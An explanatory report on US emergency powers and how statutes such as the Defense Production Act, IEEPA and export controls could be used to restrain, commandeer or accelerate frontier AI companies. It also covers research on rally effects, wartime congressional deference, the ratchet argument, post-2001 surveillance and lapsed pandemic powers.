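# Emergency powers after catastrophes and executive control over AI development

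## What are emergency powers, and how could they reach AI companies?

Emergency powers are legal powers that a government's executive branch may use in a crisis, or after a finding of threat, without new legislation. The premise, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, is that ordinary laws may not be enough for an unforeseen crisis and may take too long to amend. The executive therefore gets extra power until the crisis passes or the legislature has time to act. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) writes that American presidents have too often tried to treat this temporary authority as unlimited.

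Presidents have used such powers on steel mills, face masks, foreign bank accounts and computer chips. They have also begun to use them on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Congress wrote most of the relevant statutes long before these companies had products. Whether a power reaches them usually depends on what they buy, whom they employ and who their customers are.

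American law has no single definition of an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021) identifies four features. An emergency is sudden and of unknown length. It threatens life or well-being. Someone has to perceive it as an emergency, and the Constitution does not always specify who. It also requires immediate action that existing rules cannot fully prescribe. The third feature matters most in legal disputes, because the president usually decides whether an emergency exists.

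### Three sources of authority

Most of a US president's emergency authority comes from Congress rather than the Constitution, as Goitein (2025) points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*. Many other constitutions let a head of state suspend some or all rights after declaring an emergency. The US Constitution has no such general clause, and its only similar provision allows the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention.

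Some statutes are available at any time. The president, or an official with delegated authority, makes the finding the statute requires and then acts. The Congressional Research Service cites the example of the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct, finance and question private industry for national defense. Congress has since expanded the definition of "national defense" to include energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so the finding is rarely hard to make.

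Other statutes can be used only after the president declares a national emergency. A Senate committee counted some 470 emergency provisions in 1973, most of which required such a declaration. Later counts are lower and vary with the method. The Brennan Center's guide (2019) lists 136, while Chachko, in the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment, puts the number at roughly 150. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, finds nearly 100 provisions that require only the declaration, with no further test of fact or necessity.

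Presidents have also claimed authority directly from the Constitution. Theodore Roosevelt held that a president may do anything the nation needs unless the Constitution or a law forbids it. His successor, William Howard Taft, disagreed, arguing that every presidential act must trace back to a specific grant of power. Abraham Lincoln had acted on the broader view in 1861, when he blockaded Southern ports and enlarged the army while Congress was out of session. Congress later approved the larger army. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Constitutional authority would be the weakest of the three legal bases for an order to an AI company, so a president who wanted control of a data center would look for a statute first.

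### How a declaration works

Until 1976, a president could activate the dormant statutes by proclamation, with little procedure and no expiry date. The National Emergencies Act added procedural requirements and an expiry date. President Donald Trump's January 20, 2025 declaration of an energy emergency shows how the Act works in practice.

The president first declares an emergency by proclamation or executive order. Under the Act (printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*), the president must send the declaration to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The New Republic notes that the Act does not define "emergency", so it does not require the president to prove that one exists. Trump cited insufficient energy production as the emergency. Diamond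 regards that as a pretext because his administration was also working to block wind power.

An emergency declaration has no legal effect until the president specifies the provisions of law under which the government will act (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court*, 2026). The president can add provisions later. Trump later used the energy emergency to invoke a waiver in the Defense Production Act (DPA) that removes limits on the president's power to direct investment into domestic industry. Five DPA determinations followed on April 20, 2026.

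Each statute on the list then applies under its own conditions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law for blocking or regulating transactions with a foreign element, requires a threat that comes at least in substantial part from outside the United States. The DPA waiver requires only that an emergency be in force.

The declaration expires after a year unless the president publishes a notice of continuation and sends it to Congress during the 90 days before the anniversary. Trump renewed the energy emergency in January 2026 without further explanation. Renewal needs no vote and has become routine. In September 2026 Trump renewed the emergency that George W. Bush declared after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the 25th year in a row that a president had done so (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). Administrations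 sometimes miss the deadline. One of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the notice came late, and nobody appears to have renewed or ended the 2009 H1N1 influenza emergency.

A president can also end an emergency early, and Congress can do so by joint resolution. *National Emergencies Act* (Greene, 2025) found that only one of 16 such resolutions had become law.

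The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to late June 2026. Based on the status it gives each one, about 50 were still in force, the oldest from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property. The Fulcrum, an American news site, puts the figure at more than 50. The exact count depends on how one treats a handful of declarations, including three tariff emergencies from February 2025, for which the list shows neither a renewal notice nor a termination. Trump has since declared at least one more. On August 26, 2026, he declared an emergency over the security of the bulk-power system (the large power plants and high-voltage lines that supply the grid), according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026).

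Several of the older emergencies already relate to AI. In April 2015 Barack Obama declared one over foreign hacking, and more than eight years later Joe Biden drew on it in an executive order on AI (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*). Biden directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, so that the government could see who was renting enough computing power to train an advanced model. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but has continued the 2015 emergency, most recently in March 2026. Two other emergencies in force concern the supply chain for information technology (2019) and American investment in sensitive technologies in "countries of concern" (2023). A president might therefore be able to act against an AI company after a catastrophe without declaring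 a new emergency.

### Where an order can bite

A frontier AI company needs large amounts of specialized chips, data center space and electricity, along with a fairly small group of researchers and engineers. They produce model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The company also needs customers. An emergency order can target the company's supplies, staff, weights or customers, and it can go to someone other than the company itself.

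Chips are the most obvious target, because few firms make the best ones. Bullock and colleagues describe two ways the government might use the DPA on them. It could require chipmakers to fill its orders first. More drastically, it could use the Act's power to allocate materials, services and facilities to reserve scarce chips for companies that meet licensing conditions. They consider this second use unlikely. It would be more aggressive than any before it, and no administration had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

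In a crisis, the government could claim priority access to cloud computing. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 might also let officials close or take over data centers, if a court agreed that a data center counts as a "device" under a law about radio. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order power plants and grid operators to generate or deliver power during a shortage, which can keep a data center running or send the power elsewhere.

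US export rules can restrict what an AI company's staff work on, because they can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A control on a model's technical details could therefore stop some of the company's researchers from working on it until the Commerce Department issued a license. The same rules already require Americans to get a license before they support certain kinds of chip development in China.

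The law on weights is less settled. The Commerce Department could require a license to send unpublished weights abroad, but its rules mostly exempt software that is already public, and a ban on publishing weights would likely face a free-speech challenge. The government could more easily restrict a company's sales to customers. Under IEEPA, it might allow a company to sell subscriptions abroad only after a safety evaluation. The government is also a large customer, so it can write conditions into its contracts or stop buying. It could also try to forbid its other contractors from dealing with a company that refuses the conditions.

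### Restrain, commandeer, accelerate

Governments can use these powers in three ways. One is to restrain AI by stopping or limiting its development or release. For example, on August 26, 2022, the Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter to Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Such a letter tells one company that a named item now needs an export license. The department feared military use of certain chips in China and Russia. The requirement took effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs.

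To commandeer a company's AI is to direct it to the state's ends. The clearest example of the method comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when federal agencies used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make companies produce N95 masks and ventilators on the government's timetable. The agencies used rated orders, which a company must fill before its other customers' orders. An order for computing time could work the same way, at least in theory. An order to build a new kind of model, or to remove a model's safeguards, would be much less like the orders the mask makers received.

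A government can accelerate AI development, usually with money, electricity or faster permits. In March 2023 President Biden authorized Defense Production Act (DPA) spending on American production of printed circuit boards and on advanced packaging, the step that joins finished chips into working components. AI hardware depends on both circuit boards and advanced packaging.

A statute often leaves open whether the government should use it to speed up AI development or restrain it, and one order can do both. If the government sends scarce chips to a military project, it speeds up that project and slows every company whose chips are delayed as a result. There is disagreement over how far the government can use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to restrain companies. Critics of Biden's AI order, which used the Act to demand safety-test results from developers, objected that the law concerns production,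 not restriction. Bullock and colleagues thought this objection was legally dubious, but noted that the government had used priority orders during the pandemic only to stimulate production.

### The main American tools

Six tools come up most often in connection with AI: the DPA, IEEPA, export controls, section 706 (which legal writers often call section 606(c), after its place in the US Code), section 202(c), and procurement exclusion. Procurement exclusion means the government bars a supplier from defense or federal contracts on security grounds, for instance by designating it a supply-chain risk. Only IEEPA and section 706 depend on a declared emergency. Export controls once did too, because presidents declared emergencies to keep the rules in force when the statute behind them lapsed. That is why six entries on the Brennan Center's list are titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations".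 A permanent law has supported most of the controls since 2018.

No combination of these tools amounts to a licensing system for frontier AI. Bullock and colleagues reviewed the existing authorities, including several they thought far-fetched, and concluded that a comprehensive system would almost certainly need new legislation. The existing tools do let the executive act quickly and put pressure on particular companies.

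| Tool | What it allows | Needs a declared emergency? | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Priority orders, allocation of scarce goods, subsidies, demands for information | No, except to waive certain limits | Commandeer and accelerate; restrain in theory |
| IEEPA | Blocking or regulating transactions with a foreign element | Yes, over a threat largely from abroad | Restrain |
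| Export controls | License requirements for chips, software, technical data and some services | No | Restrain |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Closing or taking over certain electronic devices, arguably including data centers | Yes, a proclamation of war or national emergency | Restrain and commandeer, both untested on AI |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Temporary orders to generate, deliver or connect electricity | No, the Energy Secretary's own finding is enough | Accelerate; restrain if the power goes elsewhere |
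| Procurement exclusion | Barring a supplier from defense or federal contracts | No | Restrain; commandeer indirectly, as a threat |

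## Do wars and pandemics enlarge executive power, and does it shrink back afterwards?

In the usual account, a crisis enlarges executive power in four steps. The public rallies to its leader, the legislature defers, the leader declares an emergency and takes new powers, and some of those powers remain after the danger has passed. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately. Each happens sometimes but not reliably. A president can also skip the first two. Donald Trump declared the 2025 energy emergency on inauguration day, without a preceding war, attack or jump in the polls.

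### The rally effect

A rally effect is a rise in public approval of a leader at the start of a war, attack or other crisis. The political scientist John Mueller described it in *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (1970), using about 300 Gallup readings of presidential approval from 1945 to 1969. Mueller used regression to estimate the separate effects of time in office, economic slumps, major international events and war on a president's rating. A sudden event may lift approval, while a long war lowers it. Lyndon Johnson believed that the Vietnam War had lowered his poll ratings by 20 points.

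In a 1973 book Mueller defined a rally event more closely. It had to be international, involve the United States and especially the president directly, and be "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused". It did not have to go well. John F. Kennedy's approval peaked after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, although Mueller noted that the invasion also came early in Kennedy's term, when presidents tend to be popular anyway. Another political scientist, Richard Brody, later extended the record through the Reagan years. *Anatomy of a Rally Effect* (Hetherington and Nelson, 2003) reports his finding that approval was as likely to fall as to rise after summits with the Soviet Union or major turns in a war already under way. But more than three-quarters of the 45 sudden interventions, big diplomatic moves and technological shocks such as Sputnik produced a rally.

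There are two main explanations for why the public rallies behind a president in a crisis. One is that patriotism leads people to treat the president as a symbol of the nation and support the office as much as its holder. Brody objected that this could not explain why Americans rallied when Cambodian forces seized the ship *Mayaguez* in 1975 but not when North Korea captured the USS *Pueblo* in 1968. His own explanation was that rallies depend on how opposition leaders respond. When they keep quiet or offer cautious support, journalists have little criticism to report, and the public concludes that the president is doing well.

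Hetherington and Nelson think Brody has the order of events partly backwards, since opposition politicians often keep quiet because they see that the public supports the president. John Connally, a Republican presidential candidate, criticized Jimmy Carter the day after Iranians seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, but called for unity after an angry response. Hetherington and Nelson explain the *Mayaguez* puzzle by pointing out that Gerald Ford sent in the Marines, while Johnson left the *Pueblo* in North Korean hands. They think patriotism starts a rally and the opposition's behavior largely determines how long it lasts.

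The attacks of September 11, 2001 produced the largest rally on record. George W. Bush's approval in Gallup's polls rose from 51% on September 10 to 86% on September 15 and 90% on September 22. Most of the new support came from people who had not voted for Bush. Between August and late September, approval rose by 56 points among Democrats, to 84%, and by 38 points among independents. Approval among Republicans could not rise much because it was already 89%.

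Bush's rating declined slowly. It took nearly six months to fall to 80%, and in November 2002 it was still 68%. By then Democratic leaders were attacking Bush on energy and the economy, but most still backed the war on terrorism. Trust in government faded much faster. The share of Americans who trusted the federal government to do right all or most of the time rose from 30% in March 2001 to 64% two weeks after the attacks, then fell almost to its March 2001 level by July 2002. A January 2002 poll suggests that people had been judging the government mainly on the crisis, and stopped doing so as other subjects returned to the news. When interviewers first mentioned national security, 69% gave a trusting answer, compared with only 38% when they first mentioned social issues such as health care.

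### Rallies during the COVID-19 pandemic

Mueller's definition covered foreign events. The 2020 pandemic let researchers test, in many countries at once, whether a disease could have the same effect.

For *The rise of COVID-19 cases is associated with support for world leaders*, Yam, Jackson and colleagues (2020) collected about 1.4 million approval ratings of 11 leaders over the first 120 days of 2020. Approval rose with the number of confirmed cases. World leaders gained an average of 14 points, according to a summary of the study from UNC-Chapel Hill (2020), Jackson's university. US governors gained between 15 and 20 points, and Trump gained much less than most national leaders. How well a government handled the virus seemed to make little difference, since neither testing nor slowing the spread of infection affected how much a governor's approval rose.

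This design is seriously weak because cases and approval were both climbing in early 2020, and two series that climb together will correlate even if neither affects the other. Pepinsky (2020), in *COVID-19 Cases Counts, Political Support, and Cointegration*, reanalysed the Hong Kong data using day-to-day changes instead of levels, and found no positive relationship between cases and support for the territory's chief executive. Pepinsky checked only that dataset, so the result undermines the claim about case counts more than the simpler observation that many leaders became more popular that spring.

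*The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2020) used a survey of Western Europeans that was under way in March 2020 when seven countries imposed national lockdowns. The survey firm sent its invitations in batches, so some people answered shortly before their country's lockdown and others shortly after. The two groups were similar in age, education and ideology. Those who answered afterwards were about 4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the party of the prime minister or president. Their trust in government and satisfaction with democracy were also higher, by about 3% of each scale's full range. Closing schools or workplaces had no such effect.

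Bol and colleagues conclude that citizens saw the measures as necessary and rewarded the governments that took them. They do not regard the increase in support as a rally, because it did not rise with the number of deaths once they allowed for the lockdown. Dominik Schraff's *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic* uses a Dutch household survey from the same month to argue that trust was already rising before the lockdown because people feared the accelerating outbreak. If Bol and colleagues are right, a government can gain support by using drastic powers that seem to fit the danger, whereas Schraff's account implies that frightened people support whoever is in office, whatever the government does.

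People can also approve of a leader without wanting fewer limits on leaders in general. *A New Democratic Norm(al)?* compares Dutch surveys from 2017 and 2020 and finds that the desire for a strong leader rose a little, from an average score of 2.07 to 2.16, while trust in government rose from 2.42 to 2.61. People who worried more about the virus had more trust in the government but no greater desire for a strong leader. The surveys were three years apart, so the pandemic may not have caused either change.

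### Crises without a rally

Some leaders gained little or nothing from the same pandemic. In Japan the prime minister's rating slipped, as *Political Consequences of COVID-19 and Media Framing in South Korea* notes. In the United States, Trump's approval rose from 44% to 49% in mid-March 2020, according to Gallup (2020), but was down to 43% by the first half of April. By contrast, leaders' approval rose in Italy, which had exceptionally high numbers of deaths, and in South Korea, where the ruling party went on to win 180 of 300 seats in parliament.

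Gallup attributes the small rise in Trump's approval to polarization. Every president from Franklin Roosevelt to George W. Bush gained 10 points or more at least once after a major national event. Barack Obama's largest gain was 7 points, after US forces killed Osama bin Laden. A president needs support from the other party's voters to make a large gain, and Trump's approval among Democrats only rose from 7% to 13% before falling back to 7%.

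Large rallies were never common, however. In March 2026 the data journalist G. Elliott Morris published *I graphed every president's approval rating during "rally around the flag" events*, which found clear double-digit bounces in only three conflicts: the Second World War, the Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most wars fell short even though Morris used an easier test than Gallup's. He measured net approval, the share who approve minus the share who disapprove, which moves by two points whenever one person in a hundred switches sides.

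The Iran war of 2026 did not produce a rally in presidential approval either. The United States and Israel attacked on February 28 and killed Iran's supreme leader. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) reviewed public polling from the first two months and found that Trump's average approval was 41% just before the attack and 39% by April 7, when the two sides announced a ceasefire. Support for the war itself reached 50% in one early poll, was near 40% in most others and then declined. By August it was down to 31%, according to The Jerusalem Post. AP-NORC's *Trump's overall approval rating is steady* (2026) also found no rally, with Trump's approval at 36% in early February and 37% in June.

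Gas prices were part of the reason, but the public had doubts from the first week. Only 27% thought the government had tried hard enough at diplomacy before attacking, and 62% said the administration had not clearly explained its reasons. Most voters did not think Iran posed an imminent threat. Tim Malloy, a Quinnipiac University polling analyst, told The Washington Times (2026) that this was the difference from 2001, when Americans watched the World Trade Center fall.

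Evidence from other countries also suggests that rallies are the exception. Seo and Horiuchi (2022), in *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*, used surveys that were in progress when military disputes broke out between states. Across 46 disputes and 27 countries, leaders on average lost support. The Loop's *Terrorist attacks rarely increase trust in political leaders* summarizes research on jihadist attacks with similar findings. Both projects can only study events that happened during a survey. Researchers could measure the effect of the 2015 Charlie Hebdo shooting in Paris because a survey was under way in France that week, but none was under way during the truck attack in Nice a year later. Most of the disputes in such samples are also much smaller than September 11.

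In the strong cases, the country had suffered a visible blow or was fighting an enemy that few people defended, the opposition held back, and many voters outside the president's party were open to persuasion. The Iran war met none of these conditions to any great extent. Even a severe threat may not be enough if the opposition doesn't hold back. *Us And Them* (2025) found in survey experiments that vivid foreign threats did not reduce polarization by themselves, and argues that leaders of both parties also have to agree about the danger. Reminding people of a crisis can even lower support for the president. *Did the COVID-19 pandemic help or hurt Donald Trump's political fortunes?* found that when researchers drew Democrats' attention to the pandemic, their support for Trump stayed the same or fell.

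A rally in public support makes it politically easier for a president to take power, but an unpopular president can still use emergency and war powers because the legal authority doesn't depend on the polls. Trump ordered a naval blockade of Iran on April 13, 2026, and only 36% supported it in a poll a few days later.

### Does Congress defer in wartime?

Presidents have long believed that war makes Congress easier to lead, and for most of the 20th century scholars agreed without testing the claim. William Howell, Saul Jackman and Jon Rogowski published the first systematic test in *The Wartime President* (2013).

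Their method, which *War, the Presidency, and Legislative Voting Behavior* (Howell and Rogowski, 2013) also uses, estimates each legislator's ideal point, a number that places the legislator on a left-right scale based on his or her votes. The researchers estimated ideal points for the same members just before and just after a war began, and again around its end. If war makes members defer to the president, they should move toward the president's side of the scale when it starts and away again when it ends. Because the researchers followed the same people, the shift can't be explained by an election replacing members with the president's allies.

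The results differ by war. Howell and Rogowski explained on a London School of Economics blog (2013) that members of Congress moved toward the president at the start of the Second World War and the war in Afghanistan. The wars in Korea and Vietnam gave no clear evidence of a shift. Where Congress did cooperate more, that cooperation disappeared as the war ended.

Howell, Jackman and Rogowski explain the difference with their Policy Priority Model. In the model, a president judges a policy mainly by its effect on the whole country, while a member of Congress also cares about its effect on their own district. A member might oppose closing an unneeded military base because the district would lose jobs. A war that dominates national attention makes members give more weight to the national effect, so they vote more as the president would like. A limited war that few voters think about may not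 have this effect, because members have to see the policy as a national matter.

The model also explains the book's most surprising finding, that the wartime effect is larger in domestic policy than in foreign policy. Members of Congress normally give local interests more weight in domestic policy, so they have further to move toward the president's position. A president who wants new authority over a domestic industry would find this deference more useful than support for the troops.

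The size of the effect is uncertain because the United States has fought few major wars, so one or two of them can strongly affect the estimate. Different bills also come to a vote in wartime, which may make members look more favorable to the president. Presidents do well in peacetime too. A later analysis of 50 years of votes, also published by LSE (2017), estimated that the president's side can expect to win about 56% of the time in the House and almost 78% in the Senate when the country is at peace and the public is focused on domestic issues.

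A president can win more votes without receiving new powers. After September 11, 2001, Congress gave Bush both. It authorized military force within three days, with only one vote against across the two chambers, and within seven weeks it passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers. In 2026 Trump went to war with Iran without asking Congress for authorization. About 60% of Americans told pollsters he should have needed it.

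### Do emergency declarations damage democracy?

In many countries, formally declaring a state of emergency lets the executive rule by decree, ban gatherings or detain people without the usual procedures. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2021) examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline while a state of emergency was in force.

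That figure is a relative increase in risk. For example, if four in a hundred democracies would otherwise decline in a given year, a 75% increase would raise that number to seven. Most democracies under an emergency would still not decline that year.

It is harder to establish whether emergency declarations themselves weaken democracy. A coup attempt, an insurgency or an economic collapse can lead to a declaration and also weaken a democracy directly. Leaders who already intend to weaken their opponents also have a motive to declare emergencies. These explanations are hard to separate in Turkey, where the government kept a state of emergency in force for two years after the failed coup of July 2016, dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree and won a referendum that greatly strengthened the presidency. The coup attempt was real, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had wanted a stronger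 presidency for years, and the emergency decrees made the purge much easier. Statistical controls for past conflict and economic conditions cannot fully account for a leader's intentions.

Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt study emergency powers in constitutions, which usually predate the crisis and the leader in office. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), they report that nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. They scored how much extra power each constitution gives the executive and how easily it can declare an emergency, then compared what happened after natural disasters. In disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more extra power, although one would expect stronger powers to save lives. Basic human rights also suffered more where declaring an emergency was easier.

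Bjørnskov and Voigt did not expect the finding about deaths. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. That would explain the damage to rights, but it is less clear why it would cause deaths. Countries with weak institutions may both write generous emergency clauses and build poor flood defenses, and a comparison between countries cannot easily rule that out. Still, the study does not support the idea that a more powerful executive handles disasters better.

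Neither study fits the United States well. A score based on constitutions misses the statutes that give a president most of his or her emergency power. American declarations are also narrower than the ones that worry these researchers, and many of the 50 or so in force do little more than freeze foreign assets. The greater danger in the United States is that a president can use the powers opened by an old emergency declaration instead of justifying a new one.

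### The ratchet argument

The economic historian Robert Higgs made the best-known case that crisis powers persist. *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) argues that the US government grew in the 20th century largely through the two world wars and the Great Depression. Its power rose steeply in each crisis and fell only part of the way back afterwards, a pattern Higgs called the ratchet effect. The right comparison is with the size the government would have reached on its earlier peacetime trend, not simply with its size before the crisis.

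Higgs gives several reasons to expect governments to keep the powers they gain in a crisis. Governments in a crisis prefer commands to taxes because commands, such as conscription, price controls and priority orders, hide the cost from the people who bear it. The new agencies acquire staff and clients who want them to continue. Courts accept measures that later become precedents. The most important reason, for Higgs, is that people get used to the new arrangements and change their idea of what a government may properly do.

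Spending figures give only modest support to the idea that executive power stays enlarged after a crisis. Federal spending was just under 10% of the US economy in 1940 and more than 40% in 1944, but by 1948 it was back to about 11%. Legal authority provides stronger evidence, and budget figures don't measure its growth because keeping a statute in force requires no spending. In 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act to control commerce with wartime enemies, and Franklin Roosevelt used it in March 1933, in peacetime, to close every bank in the country. Congress passed the HEROES Act in 2003 mainly to protect soldiers with student loans. Joe Biden cited it in 2022 as authority to cancel around $400 billion of student debt because of the pandemic, but the Supreme Court blocked the plan.

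In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject the argument that emergency powers ratchet upward with each crisis. If the public and Congress can expand a power when they are afraid, they can cut it back when they are calm, and anyone who claims otherwise has to explain what stops them. Posner and Vermeule also note that the United States imprisoned critics of the First World War and interned Japanese Americans during the Second, but did neither on anything like that scale after 2001. If every war had permanently reduced civil liberties, Americans ought to have fewer of them now than in 1917. Where a power does survive, it may be because people learned during the crisis that it was useful.

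Their first objection works against the idea of a universal ratchet. It is weaker against the claim that particular powers persist, because the people who would have to cut a power back may not know it exists, and because Congress can leave a law in place far more easily than it can agree to repeal it. American surveillance after 2001 had both problems.

### Surveillance after September 11

On October 4, 2001, Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect some international calls and emails of people in the United States without a court order. The NSA also collected telephone and internet records in bulk, showing who contacted whom and when. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally required a court order for surveillance inside the country. Congress had cut back executive power by passing the act after it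 discovered that earlier presidents had spied on political opponents. Bush's lawyers argued that the president's constitutional authority as commander in chief overrode the act.

The public Patriot Act followed three weeks later. Congress was wary enough to set 16 of its provisions to expire on December 31, 2005, but when the time came it made 14 of them permanent.

The secret program gradually acquired a firmer legal basis. In March 2004 senior Justice Department officials refused to certify part of it and threatened to resign. In response, the administration sought approval for the program, one part at a time, from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret. The court approved the bulk collection of internet records in July 2004. In May 2006 it approved the collection of telephone records under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allows the government to demand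 business records relevant to an investigation.

The New York Times disclosed the warrantless interceptions in December 2005. In 2007 Congress passed a temporary law that allowed most of the program, and in 2008 it replaced that law with section 702, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without an individual warrant for each target. The 2008 law also gave immunity from lawsuits to the telephone companies that had helped with the secret program. A company that receives a legally doubtful order in an emergency may therefore expect similar protection if it complies.

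The telephone records program stayed secret until June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave documents to journalists. This time the government did lose a power. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported in January 2014 that it had found no terrorism investigation in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome. The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 ended the bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies, and the NSA needed a court order to query them. The NSA stopped using that system in 2019 after technical problems. Section 215 itself expired in March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on a renewal.

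Surveillance under Section 702 grew in the meantime. Congress renewed the law in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The number of foreign targets rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 269,000 in 2023, according to the US intelligence agencies' annual reports. The 2024 renewal also extended the duty to assist to other companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, and these can include data centers.

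The government kept some of the surveillance powers it took in 2001, with closer supervision than the secret program had and fewer restrictions than the 1978 law imposed. This is roughly the partial retreat that Higgs describes. The attacks may not explain all of what remained. By the early 2000s much of the world's internet traffic passed through American equipment, and the intelligence agencies would probably have asked for something like section 702 even without the attacks. But Congress would hardly have approved the bulk collection of telephone records after an open debate, and because the program was secret, nobody outside a small circle could object to it for nearly 12 years.

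### Pandemic powers that lapsed

Most of the extraordinary American measures of 2020 have ended. The Supreme Court ended the national ban on evictions in August 2021. The public health emergency that the health secretary declared in January 2020 expired on May 11, 2023, as did the rule that let border agents expel migrants quickly on health grounds. Congress ended the separate national emergency in April 2023, with the only resolution ending a national emergency ever to become law. Biden, who had already planned to let the emergency end in May, opposed the resolution but signed it.

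These powers were easier to remove than surveillance powers. Everyone could see the restrictions, which disrupted many people's lives daily through lost income or closed schools. Landlords, employers and churches had reasons to sue. Few officials wanted to keep running lockdowns, whereas intelligence agencies regarded section 702 as one of their most valuable tools. People could also see the danger recede as deaths fell and vaccines arrived, but there is no similar way to tell when the danger of terrorism has passed.

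Some pandemic measures survived where they had beneficiaries and little opposition. In late 2024 the government extended legal immunity for the makers and providers of COVID-19 vaccines and treatments through 2029. Congress repeatedly extended the rules that let Medicare, the health program for older Americans, pay for many remote medical appointments.

In many states, officials ended up with less power to respond to a pandemic than they had at the start of 2020. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 states that had passed laws permanently weakening public health powers by September 2021. Some of these laws stopped local officials from closing businesses or requiring masks, and others let legislators end a governor's emergency orders.

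## How does the Defense Production Act work, and how was it first used on AI?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950, three months after North Korea invaded the South. President Harry Truman had asked for powers over industry like those Franklin Roosevelt used in the Second World War, many of which had lapsed. Congress dismantled part of the Act after the Korean War and later widened it in peacetime.

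The original Act had seven parts, called titles. As Neenan and Nicastro (2023) recount in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, four of them let the president requisition property, fix prices and wages, force the settlement of some labor disputes and control consumer credit. Congress let those four lapse in 1953. The surviving titles are Title I, on priority orders and allocation; Title III, on funding new production; and Title VII, which includes a power to demand information and an antitrust defense for companies that cooperate at the government's request.

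Almost everything in the Act depends on how it defines "national defense". In 1950 the term covered the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies concerned with defense. *Statement of Adam G. Levin* (Levin, 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, lists the later changes. By 1992 the definition included energy production, stockpiling and space. Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security in 2009.

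Emergency preparedness is the broadest addition, because it covers measures to protect civilians from almost any hazard. After the hurricanes of 2017, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued 515 priority orders and contracts in about three months for work such as building housing and restoring electricity. Joe Biden used Title I in 2022 to relieve a shortage of infant formula. A pandemic clearly qualifies as a hazard, and an attack on the power grid by an AI system probably would too.

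In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" has turned the Act into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Presidents have used the definition broadly, but Congress widened it itself, in several laws, and has renewed the Act more than 50 times.

### Rated orders

Section 101, in Title I, lets the president require a company to accept a contract and perform it ahead of all its other work, if the president considers this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The power does not cover employment contracts, so the government cannot use it to draft an AI company's engineers.

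Presidents have delegated most of this work. Under Barack Obama's 2012 executive order, six departments share the Title I power. For example, Health and Human Services (HHS) handles health resources, and Energy handles all forms of energy. Commerce handles everything the other five do not, including chips and most computing services. Before any department can use the power for a program, the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security must determine in writing that the program supports national defense. Most of the resulting orders are routine. The Defense Department puts a priority rating in nearly every eligible contract.

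Commerce's rules for these orders are in 15 CFR part 700. A rated order must include a rating, a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count), an authorized signature and a statement that the recipient has to follow the rules. Orders rated DO take priority over unrated orders, and orders rated DX take priority over both. Few programs get a DX rating. A company that receives a rated order must use the same rating when it buys what it needs to fill the order, so the priority passes down the supply chain.

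The company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. In an emergency, the order can shorten the deadline to as little as six hours if the hazard has already occurred, or 12 hours if it is imminent.

Section 700.13 of the rules sets out when a company may refuse:

- The buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The company does not supply the item or perform the service.
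- The company makes or acquires the item only for its own use and has not filled an order for it in the past two years.
- The buyer is a private company that makes the item itself.
- Filling the order would break another order under the Act.

The company must also reject a delivery date that it cannot meet, or that would delay an earlier order with an equal or higher rating, and offer the earliest date it can meet. A conflict with an ordinary customer's order does not justify rejection. Commerce can override any of these grounds for rejection, which apply only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce".

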